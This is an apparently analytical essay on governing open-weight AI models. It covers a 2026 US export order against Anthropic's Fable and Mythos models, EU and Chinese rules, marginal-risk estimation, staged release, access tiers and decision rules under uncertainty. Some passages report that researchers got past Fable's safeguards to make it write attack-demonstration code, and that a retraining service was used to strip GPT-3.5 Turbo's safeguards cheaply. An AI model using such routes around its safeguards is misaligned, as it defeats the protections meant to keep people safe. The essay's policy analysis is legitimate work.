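The government's first attempt to use export controls against access to an AI model had none of those protections. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected defenders. Three days later, a Commerce Department letter ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

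The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and prompted it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, while Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could reproduce the attack demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is correct, though, the order took the ability away from Fable's users and left it with anyone who had a weaker model, including a Chinese one that the Commerce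 Department could not switch off.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and in private. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. To cover foreigners inside the United States, it relied on the concept of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as sending it to their home country.

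A deemed export requires someone to release the technology, and a person who chats with Fable never sees its weights or code. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could argue that users can distil a model through its answers, but the possibility of copying seems not to be enough, because its rules on deemed exports don't cover object code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

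Rozenshtein also considers the theory that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information necessary to build a cyber weapon. This theory would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking the whole model. The House of Representatives apparently also saw a gap in the law, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access.

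By 16 June, more than 125 security professionals, including Bruce Schneier and Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, had signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the order, according to Fortune (2026). They argued that defenders needed the best models to find and fix flaws in new and old code before foreign adversaries found them. The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that they also asked for more openness about how the government makes such decisions. Four days after a secret letter, outsiders could not know enough to claim, as the signatories did, that there was no "real risk to justify" the order. They had a stronger case that the order hurt defenders, because Mythos 5 had gone only to trusted defenders.

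On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that Fable's answers were the kind of informational materials that Congress has shielded from sanctions. Three days later the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Public access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

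Lifting the order left open whether using a model remotely counts as an export, but it changed how Anthropic works with the government. The company promised federal testers earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help them, and prompt reports of serious ways around its safeguards. Officials thus got, without legislation, much of what a licensing law might require. On the day of the order, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

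### How Europe and China treat open releases

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt if it publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, the exemption does not cover models whose licences forbid commercial use or require large companies to negotiate separate terms. Many open-weight models would not qualify because of such terms, including some of the new Chinese ones.

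The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and the largest Llama 3.1 model took almost four times that many. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. Compute is a crude measure of risk because a distilled model can be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. These duties then apply only if the Commission designates the model individually.

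The Commission can fine a developer and order it to withdraw or recall a model. A recall works for a closed model, but with open weights the developer can only take down its own download page. The Act also does little about people who tamper with a published model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

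Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government wants both open models and control over them, and had not decided by August how to balance the two. In a speech that July, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Open releases spread Chinese technology abroad and undercut expensive American services. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the government to stop them, because it already monitors the internet closely and a leading model needs costly hardware. A serious cyber threat to China might lead it to do so, Webster thinks.

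Webster notes that the Chinese government can stop a company from releasing weights, by law or by other means. Officials evidently did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. If Beijing required permission for each release, it could review a new model while the weights were still private, which the US Commerce Department cannot do on the usual reading of its rules. If the requirement did not cover hosted services, it would be almost the opposite of the American order in June, which targeted remote users. But by refusing permission, Beijing would lose some of the goodwill and business that open releases bring, so it has a reason to refuse sparingly.

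### What the rules can reach after a release

The rules differ more in what they can stop beforehand than in what they can do once the weights are public.

| Rule | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US classification | Keeps government-controlled work secret | Binds people with clearances, but cannot retrieve copies |
| US export rules | Can require a licence to send listed weights abroad | Generally stop applying to those weights, but still cover chips |
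| An order like that of June 2026 | Can make a company close accounts | Cannot reach people who run their own copies |
| EU AI Act | Requires tests and safeguards for the largest models | Allows fines and an end to official downloads |
| A Chinese government ban on a release | Can keep a Chinese company from publishing weights | Cannot recall copies that people have downloaded |

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. One is chips, since the largest open models need a lot of them. Another is the cloud companies that host models, which a government can order to remove certain models or refuse certain customers. Neither control would stop somebody who runs a small model on hardware they already own.

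A government could also require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. Just Security objects that this would destroy the open access that makes such models useful, while doing little about domestic misuse. A single approved user could also defeat the checks by reposting the weights. The remaining option is ordinary criminal law, which forbids breaking into a hospital's computers whether or not the attacker uses a model. It applies everywhere a government has jurisdiction, but only after an attack, and only if the police can find the attacker.

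## Comparing harms and benefits: marginal risk and graded release

The law can do little about weights that are already public, so the important decision comes before release. Whoever makes it must estimate how much harm publication would cause and whether the benefits justify it. The usual measure of harm is marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If the added harm looks too large for full publication, the developer can still choose graded release, giving access in steps or only to vetted groups.

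### From a named threat to an added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known method for estimating marginal risk. It adapts threat modelling, the computer-security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. The method has six steps, illustrated here using invented numbers for a model that might help criminals break into hospital networks.

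1. Name the threat. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because different attackers have different skills and methods. Here the threat is gangs without expert programmers who lock hospitals' files and demand a ransom.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Without the new model, the gangs make 1,000 attempts a year and 2.0% succeed, which means 20 break-ins.
3. Describe the existing defences. Patches, alarms and staff training stop the other 980 attempts, and some of these defences will work just as well against a gang that has the model.
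4. Estimate the added risk. With the model, 2.3% of attempts succeed. That makes 23 break-ins, so the release adds three.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. If hospitals used the same model to find their own weak points and brought the success rate down to 2.1%, the release would add one break-in instead of three.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The estimate of three assumes that the gangs don't try more often. If a free model attracted another 200 attempts, 2.3% of 1,200 would be about 28 break-ins, or eight more than before.

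The added risk also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. A model that describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if Wikipedia describes it equally well. Kapoor and colleagues cite two experiments from early 2024 in which language models did not give people significantly better access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet alone did. An analyst can also compare publishing a model with offering it as a service, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming the service would be safe.

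Small increases are very hard to measure. In an uplift study, researchers give some people the model and others only the usual tools, then compare the results. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 2.3% from one of 2.0% by the usual statistical standard, they would need about 37,000 attempts with the model and as many without it. OpenAI's biological experiment, one of the two from 2024, had 100 participants. With a study of that size, researchers could easily find "no significant increase" even if the model led to three extra break-ins per thousand attempts.

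### What the method showed in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons. Six of the studies left out at least part of the analysis. None of the six could therefore show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society, though this didn't make them wrong. The omissions also helped explain why researchers kept disagreeing, since they had often analysed different steps and made different assumptions about the rest.

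The method produced very different results for two kinds of misuse. Open image models had considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people. Users of one Telegram bot had already made more than 100,000 such images with older techniques. But once someone had retrained an open model on photographs of a particular person, anybody could use it without skill in editing pictures. Some of these models run on a phone, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop their spread. They recommended acting against the retrained versions and the sites that distribute the images.

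Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools, and they knew of no case in which an attacker had successfully used an open model for this. They also stated their assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. That assumption looks much weaker now that GLM-5.3 has come close to the restricted Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Because they stated it, readers can see which part of the 2024 judgment needs revising.

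Even a reliable estimate of the added harm isn't enough to decide whether to publish. Suppose the release saves businesses $200 million a year but leads to three more hospital break-ins, each costing $10 million. The savings far exceed the $30 million in losses. But the businesses keep the savings while patients have their operations cancelled, and some people would reject any calculation that puts a price on those patients' lives. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh benefits against risks and covers only dangers somebody has already thought of. It also requires rough probabilities for the outcomes, which analysts often cannot estimate.

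### How small increases add up

The main weakness of marginal risk is that small increases add up when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model raises the gangs' success rate by 0.3 percentage points. Each company compares its model with the one before and finds only three extra break-ins a year. After the tenth release, the rate has risen from 2% to 5%, and hospitals suffer 50 break-ins a year instead of 20. If each model instead raised the rate by 15% of its previous level, as the first did, the rate would reach about 8%.

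The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "slippery slope" and argue that no developer should justify an open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the company can withdraw it and lower the baseline again, but an open-weight model stays in the baseline permanently.

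OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release in August 2025 show how much a model's apparent risk depends on what it is compared with. One test covered the practical knowledge and troubleshooting skills needed for biological work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Publishing gpt-oss therefore seemed to add little risk. But the best models in the comparison, including open ones, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Although the test does not measure how often attacks would succeed, a series of small steps had brought freely available models close to expert level on it.

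### A fixed limit and its own difficulty

The usual proposed fix for marginal risk is to compare every release with the same fixed limit. The *International AI Safety Report* says that before measuring increases, companies or regulators must decide how much risk they would tolerate. If the limit for hospital break-ins were a success rate of 3%, the first three releases would pass, taking the rate to 2.9%. The fourth would take it to 3.2% and fail.

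Raman and colleagues recommend a wide margin of safety for open weights, with a limit perhaps halfway to human expert level. On the biology test, gpt-oss would have failed that standard, but it passed OpenAI's own. Bengio and colleagues report that even deliberately retrained versions stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. A fixed limit prevents gradual drift, but people can still disagree widely about where to set it. Raman and colleagues also suggest checking that both the average and the upper end of the estimated range are below the limit. If tests suggest a success rate between 2.1% and 3.4%, the developer should do more testing before publishing.

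A fixed limit is also hard to defend once other developers ignore it. The fourth company adds no more harm than each of the first three did, yet only the fourth has to hold back. If a competitor abroad publishes a similar model, the success rate rises to 3.2% anyway, and the company that obeyed the limit has given up the benefits of release to delay that rise by a few months.

The risk also changes for reasons unrelated to any release. If hospitals install patches faster, the success rate might fall to 1.5%, leaving room for several more models. If the gangs improve without AI, they might exceed the limit before anyone publishes a model. Tse and colleagues let the limit depend partly on society's resilience, its capacity to withstand and recover from harm, so the same model might be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. This is sensible, but it makes the limit movable again.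 Someone other than the developer should measure defences, because a developer eager to publish can argue that they have improved.

### What OpenAI learned from releasing GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages instead of publishing everything at once or nothing at all. It released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. Selected universities studied the model's risks in the meantime.

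Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the version released in May, 6.72 for August's and 6.91 for the largest. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, which the company considered too unreliable to use on its own. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November.

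OpenAI took the small rise from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish the largest version. The baseline had shifted in August, when OpenAI itself published the version that scored 6.72. Measured from the version released in May, the rise was more than four times as large.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 did little harm but produced only limited evidence. Nobody knows whether there would have been more misuse if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019, and GPT-2 was too weak to be of much use to criminals. Staging works best when a small version gives a fair idea of what a larger one will do, so it may miss an ability that appears only in the largest version.

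### Access through a service

OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently. In June 2020 it offered the model as a service, at first only to approved applicants, and it never published the weights. Toby Shevlane, one of the two researchers who analysed disclosure during the GPT-2 dispute, named this approach "structured access" in a 2022 paper. The developer keeps the model and lets people use it remotely, on terms that can differ between users. It can also close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. Shevlane hoped developers would also use structured access to let outside researchers study models in more depth.

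Bengio and colleagues distinguish several levels of access between a secret model and a published one. Some companies offer only a chat application, others let customers' programs send requests to the model, and a few let customers retrain it on the company's machines. Retraining can undo a model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's retraining service, using ten examples and for less than 20 cents. The safety of structured access therefore depends on what the service allows. But a company that discovers such a problem can screen the training examples or stop offering the service.

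### Tiers tied to tested capability

More recent proposals make the degree of openness depend on what tests show a model can do. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would leave most models open and let only researchers with verified credentials download the riskiest useful ones. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already work this way. Other users could experiment with those models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, without copying their weights.

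Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones. They do not list the groups in the table's last column, but those groups follow from their rules.

| Zone | What puts a model there | What the developer may do | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if outsiders remove the safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation | Only people without the hardware to run the model |
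| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, offer a service, or let approved users have the weights | People without recognised credentials, and those who need their own copy of a model offered only as a service |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend release and re-evaluate | The public, and probably most outside researchers |

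To place a model in a zone, the developer has to test the most dangerous version that outsiders could make from it. Tse and colleagues recommend retraining the model for harmful tasks and removing its safeguards, as well-funded attackers could. They also recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the developer materially changes the training data, the tools the model can use or the form of release. A model can move from yellow to green after good results, but the developer cannot move it back once its weights are public. If later evidence puts it in the red zone, hosting sites and defenders must deal with the consequences.

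This scheme keeps its red lines fixed regardless of what competitors have published, but adjusts the amount of testing to the marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want outside audits and the most intensive tests for an open model that surpasses the best closed ones, and only simplified tests for one that is well behind them.

DeepSeek's rules of December 2026 rely more heavily on comparison, because their explicit limit on unacceptable risk covers only models that match the best closed models, which keep improving. The internal committee that approves slightly weaker models may apply a fixed standard of its own. If it doesn't, DeepSeek could release increasingly dangerous models without the limit ever applying, as long as closed models stayed ahead.

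Tiers also depend on tests that developers seldom carry out. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria for adequate testing, and most met none. The paper proposed these criteria itself, so developers hadn't agreed to them. Still, without such tests nobody can be very confident which zone a model belongs in.

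No outside body checks which tier a model is placed in, either. Z.AI helped to write the framework, which cites the company's own GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, and the company decides when its models are ready to publish. Other developers can use different tiers or none. *Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025, gives the example of Anthropic, which had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make biological or chemical weapons. DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks at the time. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, but the example shows that Anthropic's caution did not bind DeepSeek.

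### The American decision to monitor, and what followed

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises the president on telecommunications, published the report in July 2024. The NTIA analysed marginal risk and concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time, but it did not rule out future ones.

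The NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of the most capable open models by collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds set in advance, and restricting access if a model crossed one. This approach fitted the evidence of 2024, when the best open models were weaker and researchers had found little added risk outside a few areas such as sexual images. But when a release is irreversible, officials who discover a danger only after publication can restrict only later models.

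President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to make open models, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to new models. The order expressly disclaimed any intention to create mandatory licensing, according to the law firm DWT (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable and Mythos.

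In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies its framework for the voluntary tests. The framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking capabilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Xinhua, relaying American press reports, adds that open models are exempt at first but might face review later if their capabilities jumped. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check what would count as a jump.

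This policy calls for early tests of closed models, which a company could still withdraw, but exempts open models, which it could not. Marginal risk offers a partial defence of this exemption. If open models repeat what closed ones could do a few months earlier, tests of the closed models give officials some warning. But those tests don't show how an open model behaves after someone removes its safeguards, and they give no warning about an open model that surpasses the closed ones.

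### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights may reduce safety. Some people who lose access to a model will use unofficial copies or turn to suppliers in countries with weaker rules, so activity that somebody could have supervised goes unsupervised. The companies behind the July 2026 letter made a more commercial version of this argument, warning that restrictions would drive users to Chinese AI, as Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*.

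Gomes's evidence is real but indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but they involve chips and publicly available AI tools, so neither shows what happens when a developer withholds weights.

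The effect on safety also depends on which users switch. A translator who switches to an unofficial copy is no more dangerous than before, though the translator's data may be less secure. A criminal who would have run downloaded weights on a private machine was never supervised. Displacement does the most damage when it affects people whose use a service could have monitored, so it is a stronger objection to cutting customers off from hosted models than to withholding weights.

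Gomes has a stronger case on inequality. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing centres, and only 30 of those offer specialised AI chips. China and the United States together have 49 cloud regions with such chips, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. Countries without the chips cannot train a leading model, but they can download a smaller one and adapt it to a local language or legal system. If developers stop publishing weights, those countries have to send their data to foreign companies and may have to wait longer for access. When the US government lifted its controls on Mythos 5, American organisations could use the model while Anthropic was still arranging to readmit international partners, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

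Falling prices for hosted models only partly reduce this inequality. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes replies that cheap access to a foreign service doesn't give a country the ability to train or adapt models itself. Vetted downloads don't fully solve the problem either, since a well-known university can prove its credentials much more easily than a small clinic or a self-taught programmer.

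How much a country loses depends on which models the restriction covers. Few institutions in a country without AI chips could run Kimi K3 at full size, so restricting only the largest models would do them little direct harm. They would still lose the smaller models that others might have distilled from those weights. Restricting small models too would harm the poorest users much more, and most of those models would probably belong in the green zone anyway.

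Gomes distinguishes restriction alone from restriction with a supervised alternative, such as subsidised use of a monitored cloud service. The alternative would keep more people within reach of oversight, but their data would often still go abroad. Gomes would prefer to let weights circulate and build safeguards into the chips that run them, but this would not affect the many ordinary chips people already own.

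The harms of open release are unequal too. A hospital with old equipment and no security staff may benefit most from a free model that summarises patients' records, but is also the easiest target for a gang using a free model to break in. A comparison that counts only access or only break-ins would miss one of these effects.

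## Deciding without agreed probabilities

An estimate of marginal risk needs at least rough probabilities, and the people arguing over open weights often cannot agree on any. In its 2024 report, the NTIA concluded that models were changing too fast for anyone to say whether the marginal risks of open weights exceeded the benefits. The report's chapter *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* lists ways to plan under deep uncertainty, such as comparing scenarios and setting dates to revisit a decision. Developers and officials cannot avoid the decision by waiting for agreement, because a developer who waits is withholding the model in the meantime.

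### Three options in one table

Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds software flaws. The developer can publish the weights, give access only to vetted defenders, or withhold the model. Nobody knows whether such models help defenders or attackers more. The payoffs below are invented and stand for the overall gain or loss to society.

| Option | Defence has the advantage | Attack has the advantage | Worst result | Largest regret |
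|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | +100 | −400 | −400 | 380 |
| Graded release | +60 | −100 | −100 | 80 |
| Withholding | 0 | −20 | −20 | 100 |

Withholding still loses 20 if attack has the advantage, because criminals may get a similar model elsewhere while defenders go without.

The maximin rule compares only the worst result of each option in the table and selects the option whose worst result is least bad, which here is withholding. It would still select withholding if graded release could gain 60,000 and lose at most 21.

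Under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, an option's regret is how far it falls short of the best choice in the same circumstances. If defence has the advantage, the best choice is open release at +100, so graded release has a regret of 40 and withholding a regret of 100. If attack has the advantage, the best choice is withholding at −20, so open release has a regret of 380 and graded release a regret of 80. Graded release is the right choice under this rule because it has the smallest maximum regret.

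Expected value does use probabilities. If p is the probability that defence has the advantage, the three options are worth:

- Open release: 100p − 400(1 − p) = 500p − 400
- Graded release: 60p − 100(1 − p) = 160p − 100
- Withholding: 0p − 20(1 − p) = 20p − 20

Open release beats graded release when 340p is more than 300, that is, when p is above about 0.88. Graded release beats withholding when 140p is more than 80, that is, when p is above about 0.57. Below that, withholding is best.

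Someone with no idea of the probability might treat both cases as equally likely. Open release is then worth −150, graded release −20 and withholding −10, so withholding is the best option. But *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) points out that this rule can give a different answer if one case is split in two. If an analyst lists "defence wins through faster patches" and "defence wins through better alarms" separately, there are three equally likely cases and p becomes two thirds. Graded release is then worth about +7 and withholding about −7, although only the list of cases has changed.

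### How easily the answers change

Modest changes to the payoffs can also change which option the other rules select. If a competitor's release would catch defenders unprepared, so that withholding loses 120 instead of 20, maximin switches to graded release. If vetted users leak the model and graded release loses 130 instead of 100, its largest regret rises to 110 and minimax regret switches to withholding. If open release could lose 1,000 instead of 400, it has the highest expected value only when p is above about 0.96.

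Adding an option can change the choice under minimax regret, even when the new option is not the one chosen. Suppose the government could also pay for an emergency replacement of vulnerable software while the developer withholds the model. This would lose 90 if defence has the advantage, since most of the work would be unnecessary, and gain 10 if attack does. Its largest regret is 190, so the rule rejects it. But the best result if attack has the advantage is now +10 instead of −20, which raises the largest regret of graded release from 80 to 110. The largest regret of withholding stays at 100, so withholding becomes the choice.

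The mathematician John Milnor compared such rules by the formal requirements each one satisfies in *Games Against Nature* (1951), which began a line of work showing that no rule satisfies every requirement that looks reasonable. A developer who already knows what it wants to do can therefore usually find a respectable rule that supports it.

None of these rules needs trial and error, so in that respect they suit a decision that people can make only once. But they do need estimates of the payoffs, which can't be based on results from the release in question because nobody has tried it. The rules also require putting a clinic's gain and a robbed hospital's loss on one scale, the step that Rittel and Webber considered wicked.

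### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle in environmental law is a better-known response to missing probabilities. Its weak form holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments adopted a version of this form in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The weak form would let officials restrict a model before anyone had used it in an attack, but wouldn't require them to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that even this form leaves open what counts as serious damage and how plausible a threat has to be.

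The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm, and makes the people who create the risk prove that the activity is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects this form in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), arguing that it gives no direction because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. It therefore forbids inaction, strict regulation "and everything in between." All three options in the table may cause a loss, so the strong principle, read literally, forbids them all. Hugging Face encountered the risk created by caution in July 2026, when filters meant to stop attackers also blocked analysis of the attack on its systems.

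*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong form as a rule about the burden of proof. A company must research the dangers of its product and show that it is safe before selling it, much as a drug maker must with a new medicine. This avoids paralysis, because the product stays off the market until the company has met the standard. But it does so by giving less weight to harm from the product's absence, such as the deaths of patients waiting for the medicine. For open weights, the rule's effect would depend almost entirely on the standard of proof. No set of tests can show that users will never find a new ability in a model, so requiring certainty would amount to a ban.

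The philosopher Stephen Gardiner narrowed the principle instead. In 2006 he proposed that people should use maximin when four conditions hold, three of which he took from John Rawls:

- They have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to results they cannot accept.
- The threats they are considering are realistic.

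The last condition keeps people from banning things because of far-fetched scenarios. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, who recommends precaution where cost-benefit analysis cannot give an answer, says scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on this condition, whatever else they dispute.

Gardiner's version no longer forbids everything, but people on opposite sides of the AI dispute would apply it differently. In the table, withholding guarantees a result no worse than −20, and open release might do 120 units better. Many people would give up those 120 units to avoid a disaster if they represent cheaper customer service, but the second condition fails if they include medical advice in places without doctors. If the model could help somebody cause a pandemic, biological weapons fit the conditions better than break-ins, since most people would find that much harder to accept than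 stolen data.

Other philosophers doubt that any single rule can settle such decisions. *There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's rule in favour of a variety of precautionary practices, with navigation as the model. In fog, a captain can slow down and post a lookout without deciding which outcome would be worst. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses Martin Peterson's argument that the precautionary principle becomes incoherent when made precise. For example, if reducing the chance of a catastrophe always comes first, a developer should give up any benefit, however large, to cut that chance by one in a trillion.

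Withholding a model has lasting effects, and so does releasing it. A clinic that goes three years without a useful model cannot get those years back. Because neither choice allows trial and error, both call for precaution. The lack of trial and error justifies extra caution about release only if the harm from release is larger or harder to repair than the harm from withholding.

### The value of waiting for information

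Waiting also gives people time to learn. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses the choice between preserving a wilderness and developing it when nobody yet knows how much preservation will be worth. Development cannot be undone, so preservation has an extra value because it lets people learn more before they decide whether to build. Economists call this quasi-option value. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Quasi-option value exists even for someone who is not especially averse to risk, but according to the OECD it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more.

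In the table, suppose p is 0.9. Without more information, the developer should publish, because open release is worth 50, compared with 44 for graded release and −2 for withholding. Suppose a perfect test could reveal which side has the advantage. The developer would then publish if defence has it and withhold if attack has it, for an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−20) = 88. The test is therefore worth up to 88 − 50 = 38, even to a developer who is fairly confident that release is safe.

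Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test is right 80% of the time, whichever side has the advantage. The developer would publish after a good result and choose graded release after a bad one, because a bad result lowers p only to about 0.69. The expected value is 66.8, so this test is worth about 17, less than half as much as a perfect test.

The value of waiting also depends on how information arrives. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would come with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some information about AI does come this way. Closed models usually reach an ability months before open ones, so researchers can study it while a developer holds back its weights. But nobody can learn how criminals use a particular set of weights until criminals have them, so researchers may learn more about this from a small or reversible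 release than from waiting.

The objection that wicked problems allow no trial and error applies only partly to graded release, because a developer that offers a model as a service can end the trial by withdrawing access. The trial provides incomplete evidence, though, because customers of a monitored service may behave differently from people who run a model privately with its safeguards removed.

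### What delay costs

The value of a test is the most that a developer should give up for it. If society loses 9 on average for each month of waiting, the perfect test justifies a delay of about four months, and the 80% test justifies less than two. With these numbers, society would lose more by waiting half a year for an evaluation than the evaluation could be worth.

Competition further reduces the value of waiting. Suppose there is an even chance that a competitor will soon publish an equally dangerous model. If attack has the advantage, that publication would cause the full loss of 400 whatever the first developer does. Withholding would then prevent the disaster only half the time, and the value of the perfect test would fall from 38 to 19. If the competitor were certain to publish, the test would be worth nothing.

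Delay can also be irreversible. The OECD notes that people may permanently lose the benefits of a policy, just as they may be unable to recover its costs. A start-up that runs out of money while waiting for a model will not reopen when the model arrives, and burglars may use a security flaw that the model would have found. Officials who delay a restriction to learn more face the Collingridge dilemma, because more people come to depend on open models every month. "Wait and see" can therefore support either side, depending on whether the delayed decision is a release or a restriction.

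### Robust decision making

Robust decision making tries to find out which disagreements matter before anyone settles them. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method for problems with no credible forecast. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as an alternative to planning for a single best-estimate future. Analysts start with a proposed policy and look for the futures in which it fails:

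1. The parties list the policies they could adopt, the things they are unsure about and the results they care about. They don't need to agree on one measure of success.
2. A computer model runs each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Software searches the failures for conditions that they share.
4. The parties compare what it would cost to avoid those failures.
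5. Analysts revise the policies and run them again.

A small version of this analysis works on the payoff table. Someone who thinks defence has a 60% chance of the advantage and someone who thinks it has an 85% chance don't need to agree, because graded release has the highest expected value at both probabilities. If they also dispute the payoffs, the analysis can show what each would have to believe to prefer open release. If L is the loss from open release when attack has the advantage, open release beats graded release only if the odds in favour of defence exceed (L − 100) ÷ 40. At a loss of 400, the odds must be better than 7.5 to 1, which is the probability of 0.88 found earlier. At a loss of 200, they must be better than 2.5 to 1.

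The method's best-known real-world test was on the Colorado River. Some 40 million people depend on the river, and seven US states share it with Native American tribes and Mexico. In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the main dams, began studying whether the river could meet demand up to 2060. The analysts combined many projections of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the dams would operate. This produced 23,508 futures, and the bureau's computer model simulated each one month by month.

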